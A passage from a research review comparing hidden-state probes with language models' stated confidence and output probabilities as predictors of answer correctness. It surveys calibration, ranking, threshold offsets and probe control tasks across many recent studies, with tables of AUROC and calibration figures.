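| Qwen3-14B, EntityQuestions | 0.812 | 0.913 | 0.529 | 0.014 |
| Qwen3-14B, NQ-open | 0.705 | 0.826 | 0.436 | 0.078 |

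Two of these rows need qualifying. GLM-4.7-Flash often drafted its answer in the middle of its reasoning, where the probe could read it. On the 423 attempts without such a draft and with a usable stated probability, the probe's lead in AUROC fell to 0.055, with a confidence interval that included zero. A similar check on GLM-4.5-Air left a lead of 0.110, clearly above zero. On NQ-open, Qwen3-14B gave no usable confidence score in 28% of its attempts, so the probe and the stated confidence cover different sets of answers.

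Overconfidence alone would not make the stated score worse at ranking correct answers above incorrect ones. Xi and colleagues argue that the score instead measures how willing the model is to commit to an answer. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) draws the same conclusion from Gemma models with 27 and 31 billion parameters.

### When the forecast is settled

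Much of a forecast is formed before the model starts to reason. On Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a probe that read only up to the end of the prompt reached an AUROC of about 0.76. The researchers also gave a 32-billion-parameter version of the model an empty reasoning block, which forced it to answer at once. On 67% of the test questions, this immediate answer matched the one the model gave most often when it could reason. Its stated confidence was also similar in the two conditions, with a rank correlation of 0.90 across questions.

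Reasoning raised accuracy by only 1.9 percentage points. When the immediate answer was wrong, reasoning led to the correct answer 4% of the time and to the same wrong answer 72% of the time. On this task, the probe and the stated probability probably both reflect how predictable the question is more than any check of the answer.

Xi and colleagues found a similar limit on factual questions. When they compared only answers to the same question, the probe's AUROC dropped to 0.650 for Qwen3-14B and 0.637 for Ministral. Choosing the answer with the highest probe score did about as well as a majority vote. The probe's large lead over stated confidence therefore comes mostly from separating questions the model can answer from those it can't.

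### Probes that read only the question

If most of the signal concerns the question, a probe should be able to work before there is an answer. Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, tested this on six open models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. They recorded the hidden state h at the last token of each question. Then they averaged these states separately for the questions the model went on to answer correctly (μ₁) and incorrectly (μ₀), and scored new questions with

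score(h) = (h − μ) · w / ‖w‖, where w = μ₁ − μ₀ and μ = (μ₀ + μ₁) / 2

The score is a position along a line rather than a probability, so the study reports AUROC but no ECE.

Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues compared the probe with the model's own prediction, from 0 to 100%, of whether it would answer correctly, and with a classifier given only the question's text, as encoded by a separate OpenAI model. They trained the probe and the classifier on TriviaQA and tested them on TriviaQA and other question sets. The "cities" questions ask which country a city is in, "sums" are problems such as 5 plus 2, and GSM8K contains school word problems that take several steps. The table gives AUROC for two of the six models.

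| Model | Questions | Stated confidence | Question text | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | TriviaQA | 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Cities | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Sums | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.86 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | GSM8K | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.53 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | TriviaQA | 0.58 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Cities | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.88 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Sums | 0.91 | 0.45 | 0.84 |
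| Llama 3.3 70B | GSM8K | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.50 |

The probe beat stated confidence on trivia and cities in all six models. On trivia, though, the text classifier beat the probe in five of the six, so much of what the probe detects there may be how difficult a question looks. The text classifier did worse than the probe on cities and sums, which suggests that the hidden states also contain information about what the particular model knows. In the table, stated confidence was the best signal only for the 70-billion-parameter model, on sums and, by a small margin, on GSM8K.

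No method predicted success on GSM8K well. Across the six models, the probe's AUROC was between 0.50 and 0.60. Probes trained and tested on the same question set worked reasonably well, so the failure is partly because a direction learned from trivia does not fit word problems. The probe also read the hidden state before the model had started working on the problem. In the forecasting study's test on competition mathematics, a probe trained on maths problems read Qwen3-8B's hidden state just before the final answer and reached an AUROC of 0.894, compared with 0.752 for the probability of the model's whole response. Xi and colleagues trained their probe on trivia and also read the hidden state after the reasoning. It still ranked answers to maths problems usefully, but its probabilities were no longer accurate.

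Other evidence is less favourable to probing the hidden state before the answer. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports that in Gemma 3 27B, a probe at the token before the answer had an AUROC of 0.59, slightly below the 0.62 of a calibrated confidence score.

### Confident errors in financial questions

A probe would be most useful where the model shows no sign of doubt. Wang (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, looked for such cases by testing Qwen3-8B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B on about 6,100 questions from FinQA, a benchmark about company filings. The models had to find the right figures in a long excerpt and calculate, for example, a growth rate. Wang sampled eight more answers to many of the same questions and counted the model as confident if all eight matched the original answer. By this measure, 19% of Qwen's answers were confident and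 wrong, compared with 14% of Gemma's and 5% of Llama's.

The probe averaged the hidden states over all the tokens of the written answer, at two-thirds of the model's depth. The study compared it mainly with the log-probabilities of the answer's tokens and with P(True), which it uses instead of a written confidence number. It also compared the probe with agreement among the eight samples, which requires eight extra answers per question. The table gives AUROC on FinQA. For the confident answers, it shows the best baseline other than agreement, since agreement is the same for all of them.

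| Model | Log-probability, all | P(True), all | Agreement, all | Probe, all | Best rival, confident | Probe, confident |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.605 | 0.692 | 0.651 | 0.786 | 0.615 | 0.766 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.705 | 0.703 | 0.820 | 0.764 | 0.550 | 0.701 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.651 | 0.657 | 0.724 | 0.776 | 0.624 | 0.755 |

Over all answers, agreement among samples beat the probe for Llama. Among the confident answers, the performance of the log-probabilities and P(True) fell close to chance, while the probe's performance fell much less. This is partly because choosing answers on which every sample agrees removes much of the variation in any signal related to agreement. These answers still matter in practice, because a check based on the model's output will miss the errors among them.

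The probe's lead was largest on errors where the model wrote down all the right figures but calculated wrongly, and on errors where it got the sign wrong. On these, a classifier trained on all the output scores together reached 0.47 to 0.61, compared with 0.70 to 0.81 for the probe. When Wang simulated a reviewer who checks the most suspicious 20% of Qwen's answers, ranking by the probe caught 45% of all errors and ranking by P(True) caught 37%. For Llama the figures were 38% and 36%.

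In Wang's control experiments, a probe on a copy of Qwen3-8B with random weights still reached an AUROC of 0.625. That model had learned nothing, so the probe could use only surface features of the text, which makes its score a fairer baseline than 0.5. Wang's probe also did not carry over to TAT-QA, another set of financial questions. Training on one set and testing on the other lowered AUROC by 0.07 to 0.16, and the probe then usually did worse than the output scores. The probe therefore detects something more specific to the task than a general sense of being right or wrong.

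### Confidence that hardly varies

*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) cites a finding that instruction-tuned models with three to nine billion parameters state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are right. *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3-9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026) treats this as a fault in the measurement rather than as poor calibration. It checks whether a model's confidence numbers carry any information about individual answers before trying to calibrate them.

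A low ECE can hide this fault, as Ferdous found with Qwen2-VL-2B on food photographs. On undamaged photographs, stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.49, while the average probability of the answer's tokens had an AUROC of 0.92. A chart of confidence against accuracy shows no difference between the two signals, because the model was right 99% of the time and both signals were high throughout.

The gap of more than 0.4 depends on a single wrong answer out of 100. With one error, AUROC is the share of right answers that score higher than the wrong one. The wrong answer's token probability was lower than that of 92% of the right answers, while its stated confidence was nearly the same as that of the other answers. Ferdous gives a confidence interval of 0.86 to 0.97 for the token probability's AUROC, but the method resamples the same 100 images, so it can't show how a different error would have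 changed the result.

Conditions with more errors give a better test. On photographs with strong glare, where the model made 13 errors, token probability ranked answers better than stated confidence did, at 0.91 to 0.69. On the darkest photographs, the model was right only 22% of the time but still stated an average confidence of 0.87. Both signals ranked answers about equally badly there, at 0.68 for stated confidence and 0.62 for token probability. SmolVLM, the other model in the study, gave a readable confidence number in only one of five trials, so the study could not compare the two signals for that model. Ferdous did not train a probe, so the gap is between two kinds of output.

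### Equal calibration error, unequal resolution

Ghosh and colleagues tested whether these signals differ in calibration. They preregistered the prediction that agreement among ten sampled answers would have the lowest ECE, followed by a probe and then stated confidence. In five Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, the ECEs were 0.043 for agreement, 0.037 for the probe and 0.036 for stated confidence. The differences were too small to distinguish from chance, so the prediction failed.

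To see what ECE had missed, they split the Brier score into three parts. After grouping the answers into bins by score,

Brier ≈ reliability − resolution + uncertainty

reliability = Σ_k (n_k / N) · (p_k − y_k)²

resolution = Σ_k (n_k / N) · (y_k − y)²

uncertainty = y · (1 − y)

where n_k of the N answers fall in bin k, p_k is the average score in that bin, y_k is its share of correct answers, and y is the share of correct answers overall. Reliability is a calibration error like ECE, but with squared differences, so lower is better. Resolution measures how far the bins' success rates spread out from the overall rate, and higher is better. Uncertainty depends only on the questions and is the same for every signal. A model that always states the overall success rate scores zero on both.

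The next table covers the 842 questions for which Ghosh and colleagues had all three signals. The models answered 28.15% of these correctly, so uncertainty is 0.2815 × 0.7185 ≈ 0.202.

| Signal | ECE, 15 bins | ECE, 10 bins | Reliability | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.037 | 0.033 | 0.002 | 0.032 | 0.171 |
| Probe | 0.050 | 0.034 | 0.002 | 0.052 | 0.152 |
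| Agreement among samples | 0.070 | 0.068 | 0.008 | 0.064 | 0.147 |

The probe's Brier score is 0.152, which is its reliability (0.002) minus its resolution (0.052) plus the uncertainty (0.202). Almost all of its advantage over stated confidence comes from resolution, since their reliability is nearly equal. Agreement had the worst ECE but the best Brier score. The difference in ECE between stated confidence and the probe nearly disappears when the answers are grouped into 10 bins instead of 15.

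The equal ECEs are less informative than they seem, because Ghosh and colleagues had calibrated the stated confidence separately for each model and question set. After calibration, stated confidence never went above 0.5 in nine of the ten combinations in the matched data. Almost any signal can reach a low ECE with this kind of calibration. The probe was also at a disadvantage, because Ghosh and colleagues trained it on agreement rather than correctness and read the hidden state before the model had written anything. It still separated right answers from wrong ones better than stated confidence did.

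### Which gaps rescaling can close

Rescaling that keeps the scores in order can close a gap in calibration but not one in ranking. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) compares two probes with several output-based signals before and after Platt scaling, which passes each score through a fitted S-shaped curve. Before scaling, the linear probe had the best Brier score, and the output signals scored between 0.222 and 0.663. After scaling, the linear probe's Brier score was 0.184 and the best output signal's was 0.187, and an output signal had the lowest ECE. For the forecasting study's mathematics test, the researchers trained a version of Qwen3-8B to state calibrated confidence. The probe still ranked its answers best, but rescaled stated confidence had a slightly lower ECE than the probe, 0.125 against 0.143.

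A correction fitted on one kind of question can fail on another. Ferdous fitted one on undamaged photographs, and it lowered ECE in most conditions but raised it from 0.650 to 0.756 on the darkest images. Probes also need labelled examples, so their calibration can fail in the same way. This happened when Xi and colleagues applied a probe fitted on trivia to mathematics.

Eternis-Forecaster 8B is the only model above with a gap in calibration alone. GLM-4.5-Air and the two models Xi and colleagues tested have gaps in both ranking and calibration. GLM-4.7-Flash has a clear calibration gap and an uncertain ranking gap. The question-only probes and Wang's financial probes rank better than stated confidence, but neither study measured ECE. Ghosh and colleagues found that probes separated right from wrong answers better but were no better calibrated.

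No laboratory appears to have published a comparison of a probe with stated confidence on its own current frontier model. The closest work is from 2022, when Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to predict whether they would answer correctly. The open models give mixed evidence on whether the gap shrinks with size. In the question-only study, the probe's lead over stated confidence was smaller for the 70-billion-parameter Llama than for the 8-billion-parameter one, at 0.25 against 0.30 on trivia and 0.19 against 0.23 on cities. On sums, the larger model's stated confidence did better than the probe. But the probe's lead on trivia was only 0.12 for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen, and all these models differ in more than size.

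## Is the missing information already in the output probabilities?

The probe–report gap may be due to a badly placed cut-off between YES and NO, with the model's output scores already containing the information the probe found. Villuri and colleagues make the strongest case for this explanation, tracing most of the gap in a logic task with small models to one misplaced cut-off. Liu and colleagues had already argued in 2023 that much of the probe's advantage comes from better calibration.

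### Disagreements on uncertain questions

Liu and colleagues tested GPT2-XL and GPT-J on yes–no questions from web searches (BoolQ), science exam questions with one right and one wrong answer (SciQ), and true and false claims written by crowdworkers (CREAK). They took the more probable of the two possible answers as the model's own judgment. The probe read the last layer's hidden state after the question and answer. The table gives the percentage each method got right. The last column gives the result of mixing the model's and the probe's probabilities, and a dash means the mixture did not improve on the probe.

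| Model and dataset | Model's probabilities | Probe | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL, BoolQ | 61.8 | 62.9 | – |
| GPT2-XL, SciQ | 76.1 | 78.8 | 79.7 |
| GPT2-XL, CREAK | 51.1 | 63.5 | – |
| GPT-J, BoolQ | 61.8 | 62.5 | 62.7 |
| GPT-J, SciQ | 84.1 | 88.6 | 90.5 |
| GPT-J, CREAK | 50.4 | 71.0 | 71.3 |

Sorted by how confident the probe and the model were, most of their disagreements were of two kinds. In "confabulation", the model is confidently wrong and the probe is unsure. In "heterogeneity", the two do well on different questions. Only CREAK had many disagreements of a third kind, "deception".

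Confabulation can raise a probe's accuracy even when the probe has little information. Suppose the model gives a wrong answer a probability of 0.95 and the probe gives it 0.45. The probe is counted as correct and the model as wrong, although the probe's score is close to 0.5. The probes trained on GPT-J were well calibrated on all three datasets, while the model's own probabilities were poorly calibrated on BoolQ and CREAK. Liu and colleagues attribute much of the probes' advantage to this difference.

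Better calibration changes which of two answers is more probable only if it moves questions across the 50% line, and the study reports no attempt to move that line. The largest gap, on CREAK, is also the least secure, because both models were at chance there and Liu and colleagues, who used one prompt per dataset, thought a better prompt would probably change the result. The probe also had the advantage of labelled training examples, and GPT2-XL overtook it on SciQ and CREAK after fine-tuning. On SciQ, the mixture beat GPT-J's probe by 1.9 points, so the output probabilities contained information the probe had missed.

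### One edit between true and false

Villuri and colleagues wanted a task with exact labels and an answer too short to contain any clues. They wrote out 30 logical structures, each a proof of 8 to 16 steps, in 20 subject areas, which gave 600 sets of premises, each with a conclusion that follows from them. A language model then made a single edit to each conclusion so that it no longer followed. In 527 cases the edit turned a positive claim into a negative one or the reverse, and in 46 it replaced one entity with another from the premises. The other 27 edits swapped two parts of the sentence. For example, a conclusion about an application that builds and a module that has passed its tests became one about a module that builds and an application that has passed its tests.

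The tested model received the premises and one candidate conclusion and had to answer YES or NO. There were 600 true and 600 false conclusions, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. The researchers trained each probe on 29 of the 30 structures and tested it on the one left out, so it could not succeed by recognising a proof from its training data. They repeated this for every structure and chose the probe's layer using only the training structures.

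Qwen3-0.6B, the smallest model in the study, answered YES all 1,200 times. It also answered YES to another 503 false conclusions generated by fixed rules instead of a language model. Swapping the order of the two options made no difference. When the researchers negated the question, which reversed every correct answer, accuracy fell to 38%. Yet a probe on one of the model's middle layers separated true from false conclusions with an AUROC of 0.964.

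Some of that score comes from the conclusions alone, because a negated sentence often looks implausible even without the premises. A probe without access to the premises reached 0.817. It did worst when the false conclusion used the same words in different roles, scoring 0.592 compared with 0.915 for the probe with access to the premises. The hidden states therefore reflect some checking of the conclusion against the premises, along with a good deal of plausibility.

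### A cut-off in the wrong place

The output margin, the score of YES minus the score of NO, can help separate true from false conclusions even when the model gives them all the same answer. Suppose a model judges eight conclusions, with margins of 6.0, 5.5, 5.0 and 4.2 for the true ones and 4.5, 3.8, 3.5 and 3.0 for the false ones. Every margin is above zero, so the model answers YES to all eight and is right on four. But in 15 of the 16 pairs of a true and a false conclusion, the true one has the higher margin. The exception is the true conclusion at 4.2, which ranks below the false one at 4.5. Moving the cut-off from 0 to 4.0 would make seven of the eight answers correct.

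Villuri and colleagues measure the threshold offset, which is how far the cut-off is from the data, by dividing the average margin by the standard deviation of the margins. In the example, the offset is 4.44 / 0.96, or about 4.6 standard deviations. They found the same offset in Qwen3-0.6B. Its margin was positive on every item, but the margin still ranked the conclusions with an AUROC of 0.887, without a probe or training.

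They then fitted a single cut-off on 29 structures and tested it on the thirtieth. Accuracy rose from 50.0% to 81.0%. Placing the cut-off at the median margin worked just as well and needed no labels, only the knowledge that half the conclusions were true. Burns and colleagues had made a similar correction to their models' output scores. The probe was right 89.8% of the time, so the misplaced cut-off accounts for about 31 of the 40 points by which the probe beat the model's verdicts.

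The cut-off has to be refitted for each prompt. A cut-off fitted on one wording gave 77% to 83% accuracy on wordings with a similar offset, but 63% to 75% on wordings whose offset differed by two standard deviations. An established method that estimates a model's bias by replacing the question with meaningless placeholders reached only 55.9%. The offset seems to depend on the content of the prompt.

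Putting four worked examples in the prompt had much the same effect as moving the cut-off. The offset fell from 4.64 standard deviations to 0.01 and accuracy rose to 81.9%, while the margin's AUROC hardly changed, from 0.880 to 0.893. The examples did reorder some items, since the rank correlation between the margins before and after was 0.79. Letting the model reason at length before answering raised accuracy to 90.2%, more than any cut-off on the original margins could achieve, so reasoning probably adds computation instead of just moving the cut-off.

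To test whether the offset explains other failures, the researchers ran five models with three wordings, four pairs of answer labels and both option orders. In the 90 combinations with meaningful labels, such as YES and NO, accuracy fell as the offset grew, with a rank correlation of −0.93. This correlation alone is weak evidence, because a larger offset must eventually reduce accuracy on balanced data. The stronger evidence is that the ranking stayed fairly stable while the verdicts changed. In Qwen3-4B, refitting the cut-off for each prompt reduced the standard deviation of accuracy across prompts from 0.107 to 0.022.

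The 0.6B model already had an offset of 2.6 standard deviations before any training on human preferences, so that training did not create this offset, although rewarding agreeable answers could plausibly lead a model to always say YES. The untuned 4B model had almost no offset.

### Three ways to fail

Villuri and colleagues use the margin and the probe together to diagnose why a model's verdicts are no better than chance.

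| Failure | Margin | Probe | What would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miscalibrated | ranks well | ranks well | a new cut-off or a better prompt |
| Concealed | near chance | ranks well | access to the hidden states |
| Absent | near chance | near chance | nothing, since there is no verdict to recover |

They tested the diagnosis on a maze task. An ant starts at the origin of a grid and makes a series of moves, and the model must say whether a stated final position is correct. Each false position was the true endpoint of another path with the same number of steps, so the position alone did not reveal whether it was correct. A probe given only the position scored exactly 0.500.

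Qwen3-0.6B again answered YES every time. On paths of four to six moves, the margin reached 0.538 and the probe 0.581, so there was little to recover. On paths of two or three moves, the margin reached 0.587 and the probe 0.704. This fits the researchers' account less well than the logic result does, though they treat it as a smaller version of that result. The margin on these shorter paths is close to chance, and the probe's lead of 0.118 is larger than on the logic task. When the model only partly computes the answer, more of the signal may fail to reach the output. In Qwen3-1.7B, the margin reached 0.799, and a fitted cut-off raised accuracy from 52.5% to 70.9%.

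Another failure, not in the table, occurred when the model had to answer "B" for a supported conclusion and "A" for an unsupported one. The margins of larger models could then reverse. In Qwen3-4B, with one order of the options, the margin's AUROC was 0.03, so it ranked almost every pair backwards. Changing the cut-off cannot correct a reversed ranking, and the corrected accuracy stayed near 50%. The output scores contained the information, but the model had attached it to the wrong letters.

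The probe's lead on the logic task shrank quickly with size.

| Measure | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, free answer | 50.0% | 93.2% | 84.8% |
| Accuracy, forced to choose YES or NO | 50.0% | 92.3% | 94.3% |
| Accuracy, margin with fitted cut-off | 81.0% | 92.7% | 94.2% |
| AUROC, margin | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| AUROC, probe | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |
| Probe's lead in AUROC | 0.076 | 0.010 | 0.008 |

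The 8B model did worse than the 4B model when it could write freely, because 113 of its 1,200 replies contained neither YES nor NO. Reading the margin directly avoids this problem. The probe's lead of 0.008 is barely distinguishable from zero, but both scores are close to 1, so the probe had little room to do better. A harder task might show a larger lead at the same size.

### When the model writes the conclusion itself

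Villuri and colleagues designed the YES–NO task after auditing the more common kind of study, in which a model writes its own answer and a probe predicts whether it is correct. They had models write conclusions from the premises, then compared the probe with a predictor based on ten features of the visible answer, such as its length, format and completeness. With correctness labels based on matching keywords, the predictor reached an AUROC of 0.870 on new structures and the probe reached 0.856. The gap widened with labels from two independent language-model judges, which agreed at least 99% of the time. On Qwen3-4B under strict marking, the predictor scored 0.947 and the probe 0.818.

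The models often failed by writing fragments or half a conclusion, so anyone reading the answer could see the error. The keyword labels were also unreliable, marking 15.7% of answers correct when the judges accepted only 5.5% under strict marking. These labels depend on an answer's wording, so a probe can predict them by detecting the wording. Four measures of difficulty alone, including the number of premises and the length of the prompt, did better than probes that read the hidden state before the answer.

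*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) reports a similar result. For predicting correctness, hidden states added at most about three points to the best prompt-based baseline, which is within the noise between test folds. They helped much more in predicting whether a model would refuse or make something up, which is a decision the model itself makes.

The audit shows that studies need a text-only baseline to show that these probes detect more than visible features, but it does not prove that the probes detect only those features. The objection is weaker against the factual study by Gekhman and colleagues, which compares short answers to the same question.

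### Other tasks and larger models

Correctness probes and output scores also perform similarly in code generation. In *A Heckler in the Hidden State*, Miglani, Chadha and colleagues (2026) compared programs that passed their tests with programs that failed the same tests. In DiffuCoder-7B, which writes code by repeatedly revising a partly masked program, the probe's AUROC was 0.842, against 0.838 for a score based on how spread out the token probabilities were. In Qwen2.5-Coder, the probe reached 0.677 and the log-probability of the program reached 0.703. These figures come from only 19 and 56 programming problems. The researchers also chose the probe's layer using the same scores they report, which favours the probe.

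The evidence from Villuri and colleagues comes from synthetic tasks in English and models of up to eight billion parameters. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, looked at misplaced cut-offs in 44 open models of 0.6 to 70 billion parameters. Their questions ask whether it is wise to use a tool in a given situation, such as a humidifier in a very dry room. A rule computes how much each action would help, with zero as the boundary between Yes and No. They then fitted

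P(Yes) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a · (ΔU − τ)))

where ΔU is the computed benefit, a is the model's sensitivity, and τ is its criterion, the benefit at which it says Yes half the time. A model with a well-placed cut-off has τ near zero.

Of the 21 models with a reliable estimate, 18 had a positive criterion τ, meaning they said Yes too rarely. Size did not determine τ, since two 24-billion-parameter releases of Mistral-Small had values of +2.18 and −1.10. Within several model families, though, τ was closer to zero in larger models. For four of the 16 models that also answered reversed questions, most of the bias was a preference for the word "No".

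Dong and colleagues could also shift the criterion on its own. They added a direction to a model's activations to change how readily it said Yes, then trained the model to imitate its altered copy. In four models this moved the criterion without significantly changing sensitivity. They measured only the models' answers, so their results don't show how much better a probe would have ranked the same questions, but they do show that misplaced cut-offs are common in models with well over eight billion parameters. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) likewise found strong preferences in current instruction-tuned and reasoning models, with some favoring Yes and others No.

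### Gaps that a new cut-off cannot close

Even on the logic task, the probe was right on 52 (63.4%) of the 82 items that Qwen3-4B got wrong. But the probe's overall accuracy was 95.0% and the model's was 93.2%, which implies that the probe was wrong on about 30 items the model had answered correctly. Always trusting the probe would therefore add only about 22 correct answers in 1,200.

In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) replies to Villuri and colleagues that a misplaced cut-off cannot explain a model ranking false statements above true ones. Laubrock found this reversed ranking with negated statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China". The test used 748 pairs of statements, one true and one false, and compared six base models, which have only learned to continue text, with their post-trained versions, which have learned to act as assistants. The table converts Laubrock's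 sensitivity scores to AUROC, and "Answers" refers to ranking statements by the model's relative preference for "True" over "False".

| Model | Probe, base | Answers, base | Answers, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.99 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 1.00 | 0.27 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 1.00 | 0.52 | 0.99 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.00 | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3 8B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

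The base versions of OLMo 2 and Apertus almost always answered "False", so they also had a misplaced cut-off, but correcting it would not have been enough. Even reversing Apertus's answers would give only 0.73, far below the probe. Laubrock suggests that these base models responded to whether the city and country belong together, regardless of the "not", though the study did not check this for individual statements. The two Gemma base models put less than a third of their probability on the two answer words, so their scores are less reliable.

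After post-training, every model's answers ranked the statements almost perfectly, so on this task the threshold account holds for the kind of model people use, but it fails for some of the base models. Laubrock also found reversed rankings after post-training on a different task, judging whether a person or an AI wrote German texts. On newspaper texts, Qwen3 8B's answers had an AUROC of about 0.24, while the typical probe reached about 0.97. Simple word counts did as well as the probes there, so the models were misusing ordinary cues of style.

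Park, Pyun and Jo (2025), in *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions*, propose a different explanation. They trained one probe to predict the correct option and another to predict the option the model would pick. In later layers of the models they tested, the two probes' directions were almost at right angles. They conclude that the model's knowledge and its choice lie in different parts of the hidden state, in which case a new cut-off would not be enough.

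However, an angle is weak evidence for that. In Qwen3-4B, the direction behind the margin separated true from false conclusions as well as the best probe direction did. Yet in the models Villuri and colleagues measured, that direction was always at least about 75 degrees from the line joining the average true and average false hidden states. Hidden states have so many dimensions that two directions can be far apart and still give nearly the same ranking.

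The gap in multiple-choice questions also depends on the subject. On TruthfulQA, the probe was 21.3 points more accurate than Qwen2.5 7B and 19.6 points more accurate than Llama 3.1 8B. On four benchmarks of school, science and medical knowledge, the difference was between −0.6 and +0.2 points. On BBQ, a test of social stereotypes, about half the questions call for the answer "undetermined". Llama chose it 13% to 27% of the time and the probe 38% to 51%. An offset in the output against that answer would produce this pattern, but so would knowledge in the hidden states that doesn't affect the output. Accuracy figures alone can't distinguish the two.

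Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026), in *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, report a much larger gap in ranking. They gave models of three to eight billion parameters multi-step arithmetic problems and sometimes planted an error in an earlier step. A probe detected the planted error with an AUROC above 0.98, while the best score based on output probabilities had an AUROC between 0.57 and 0.69. But the output-based scores measured the model's uncertainty about the tokens it wrote next, and the researchers did not compare the probe with a margin on a direct question about the earlier step. The probe was near chance at predicting whether the error would spoil the final answer, scoring between 0.47 and 0.53.

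The probe's lead over P(True) on open factual questions is still the hardest result to explain with the threshold account. Gekhman and colleagues measure only how well each method ranks the candidate answers, so changing the cut-off cannot close the gap, though a better prompt might narrow it. In SmolLM2-1.7B, the margin's AUROC on the logic task ranged from 0.60 to 0.82 depending on the prompt, so in some models the wording changes the ranking as well as the cut-off.

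## Does the probe detect truth or only something correlated with it?

A probe can rank answers better than the model's own scores do without ranking them by truth. Training fits the probe to whatever in the hidden states separates correct answers from wrong ones, and the two tend to differ in several ways at once. Correct answers usually concern better-known subjects and easier questions, sound more plausible, and appear in settings that call for honesty. A probe that relied on any of these cues would score well on test data with the same pattern.

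### Control tasks

This worry predates truth probes. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) asked whether an accurate probe reveals something about the model or has merely learned the task from its own training data. They trained probes on ELMo, an early language model, to predict each word's part of speech from 45 tags. For a control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. ELMo can't have learned these tags, so a probe can succeed only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. Hewitt and Liang define selectivity as the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

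| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes are equally accurate on the real task, but the large network could have memorised almost all of that task. The control also changed which layer looked better. A linear probe was 0.6 points more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second, but its selectivity was 5.4 points higher on the second. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer makes it easier to identify the word itself.

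*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) agrees that probes need baselines but objects to using the control task as one. It argues that random tags that ignore context do not resemble natural language, and that the best possible model for the control task would only memorise the tags.

Memorisation is also less of a danger for truth probes tested on new statements or new topics. Most of the words in Hewitt and Liang's test data had appeared in training, but the items used to test a truth probe usually have not. The closest equivalent to their control task is to shuffle the truth labels before training, after which the probe should score at chance on new items. Kirin ran this check on probes that pick the best of several candidate answers. They scored 0.33 to 0.42 where chance was 0.28, and he has not found out why.

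Testing with shuffled labels cannot reveal that a probe relies on a cue that accompanies truth in both the training and the test data. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) tested Azaria and Mitchell's classifier and Burns and colleagues' CCS method, and found that both fail to generalise in very basic ways. They used LLaMA 30B, according to their summary, *Still no lie detector for LLMs*. They argue that such methods are unlikely to work even if language models have beliefs. In the summary, they also reject several arguments that language models cannot have beliefs, so their criticism is of the probing methods.

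The CCS training loss favors probes that find a property that exactly one of a statement and its negation has. Truth is such a property, but on questions where most people agree, so is being widely believed. Training on statements labeled true or false does not remove this ambiguity if the true statements in the training data are also the widely believed ones.

### Recall strength

*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* argues that probes mostly detect whether a model is drawing on something it has learned about the subject. Barack Obama's name often appears near "Chicago" in training data, so a model may wrongly complete "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago". The same association leads to correct answers to some other questions about him. For an obscure person, the model has nothing to draw on and may produce any plausible city.

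The researchers had Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B complete 12,293 factual sentences, then sorted the wrong answers into two groups. They blocked attention from the subject's name to the last token, so the model could no longer use the name there, and measured how much its next-token probabilities changed. They counted an error as association-driven if the change was larger than the average for correct answers, and as ungrounded otherwise. Llama gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 association-driven errors and 7,381 ungrounded ones.

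The table gives the AUROC of three signals for separating each kind of error from correct answers. The probe reads the last token's hidden state, and page views are the average monthly views of the subject's Wikipedia page.

| Signal | Llama, association | Llama, ungrounded | Mistral, association | Mistral, ungrounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.92 |
| Answer probability | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.46 | 0.89 |
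| Page views | 0.48 | 0.87 | 0.52 | 0.84 |

A subject's page views separate ungrounded errors from correct answers almost as well as the probe does, so much of the probe's success there could come from distinguishing famous subjects from obscure ones. On association-driven errors, page views and answer probability don't help, while the probe still provides a weak signal. Fine-tuning Llama to refuse also worked better on ungrounded cases. It refused 82% of new ungrounded cases after training on that kind, but only 33% of new association-driven cases after training on those.

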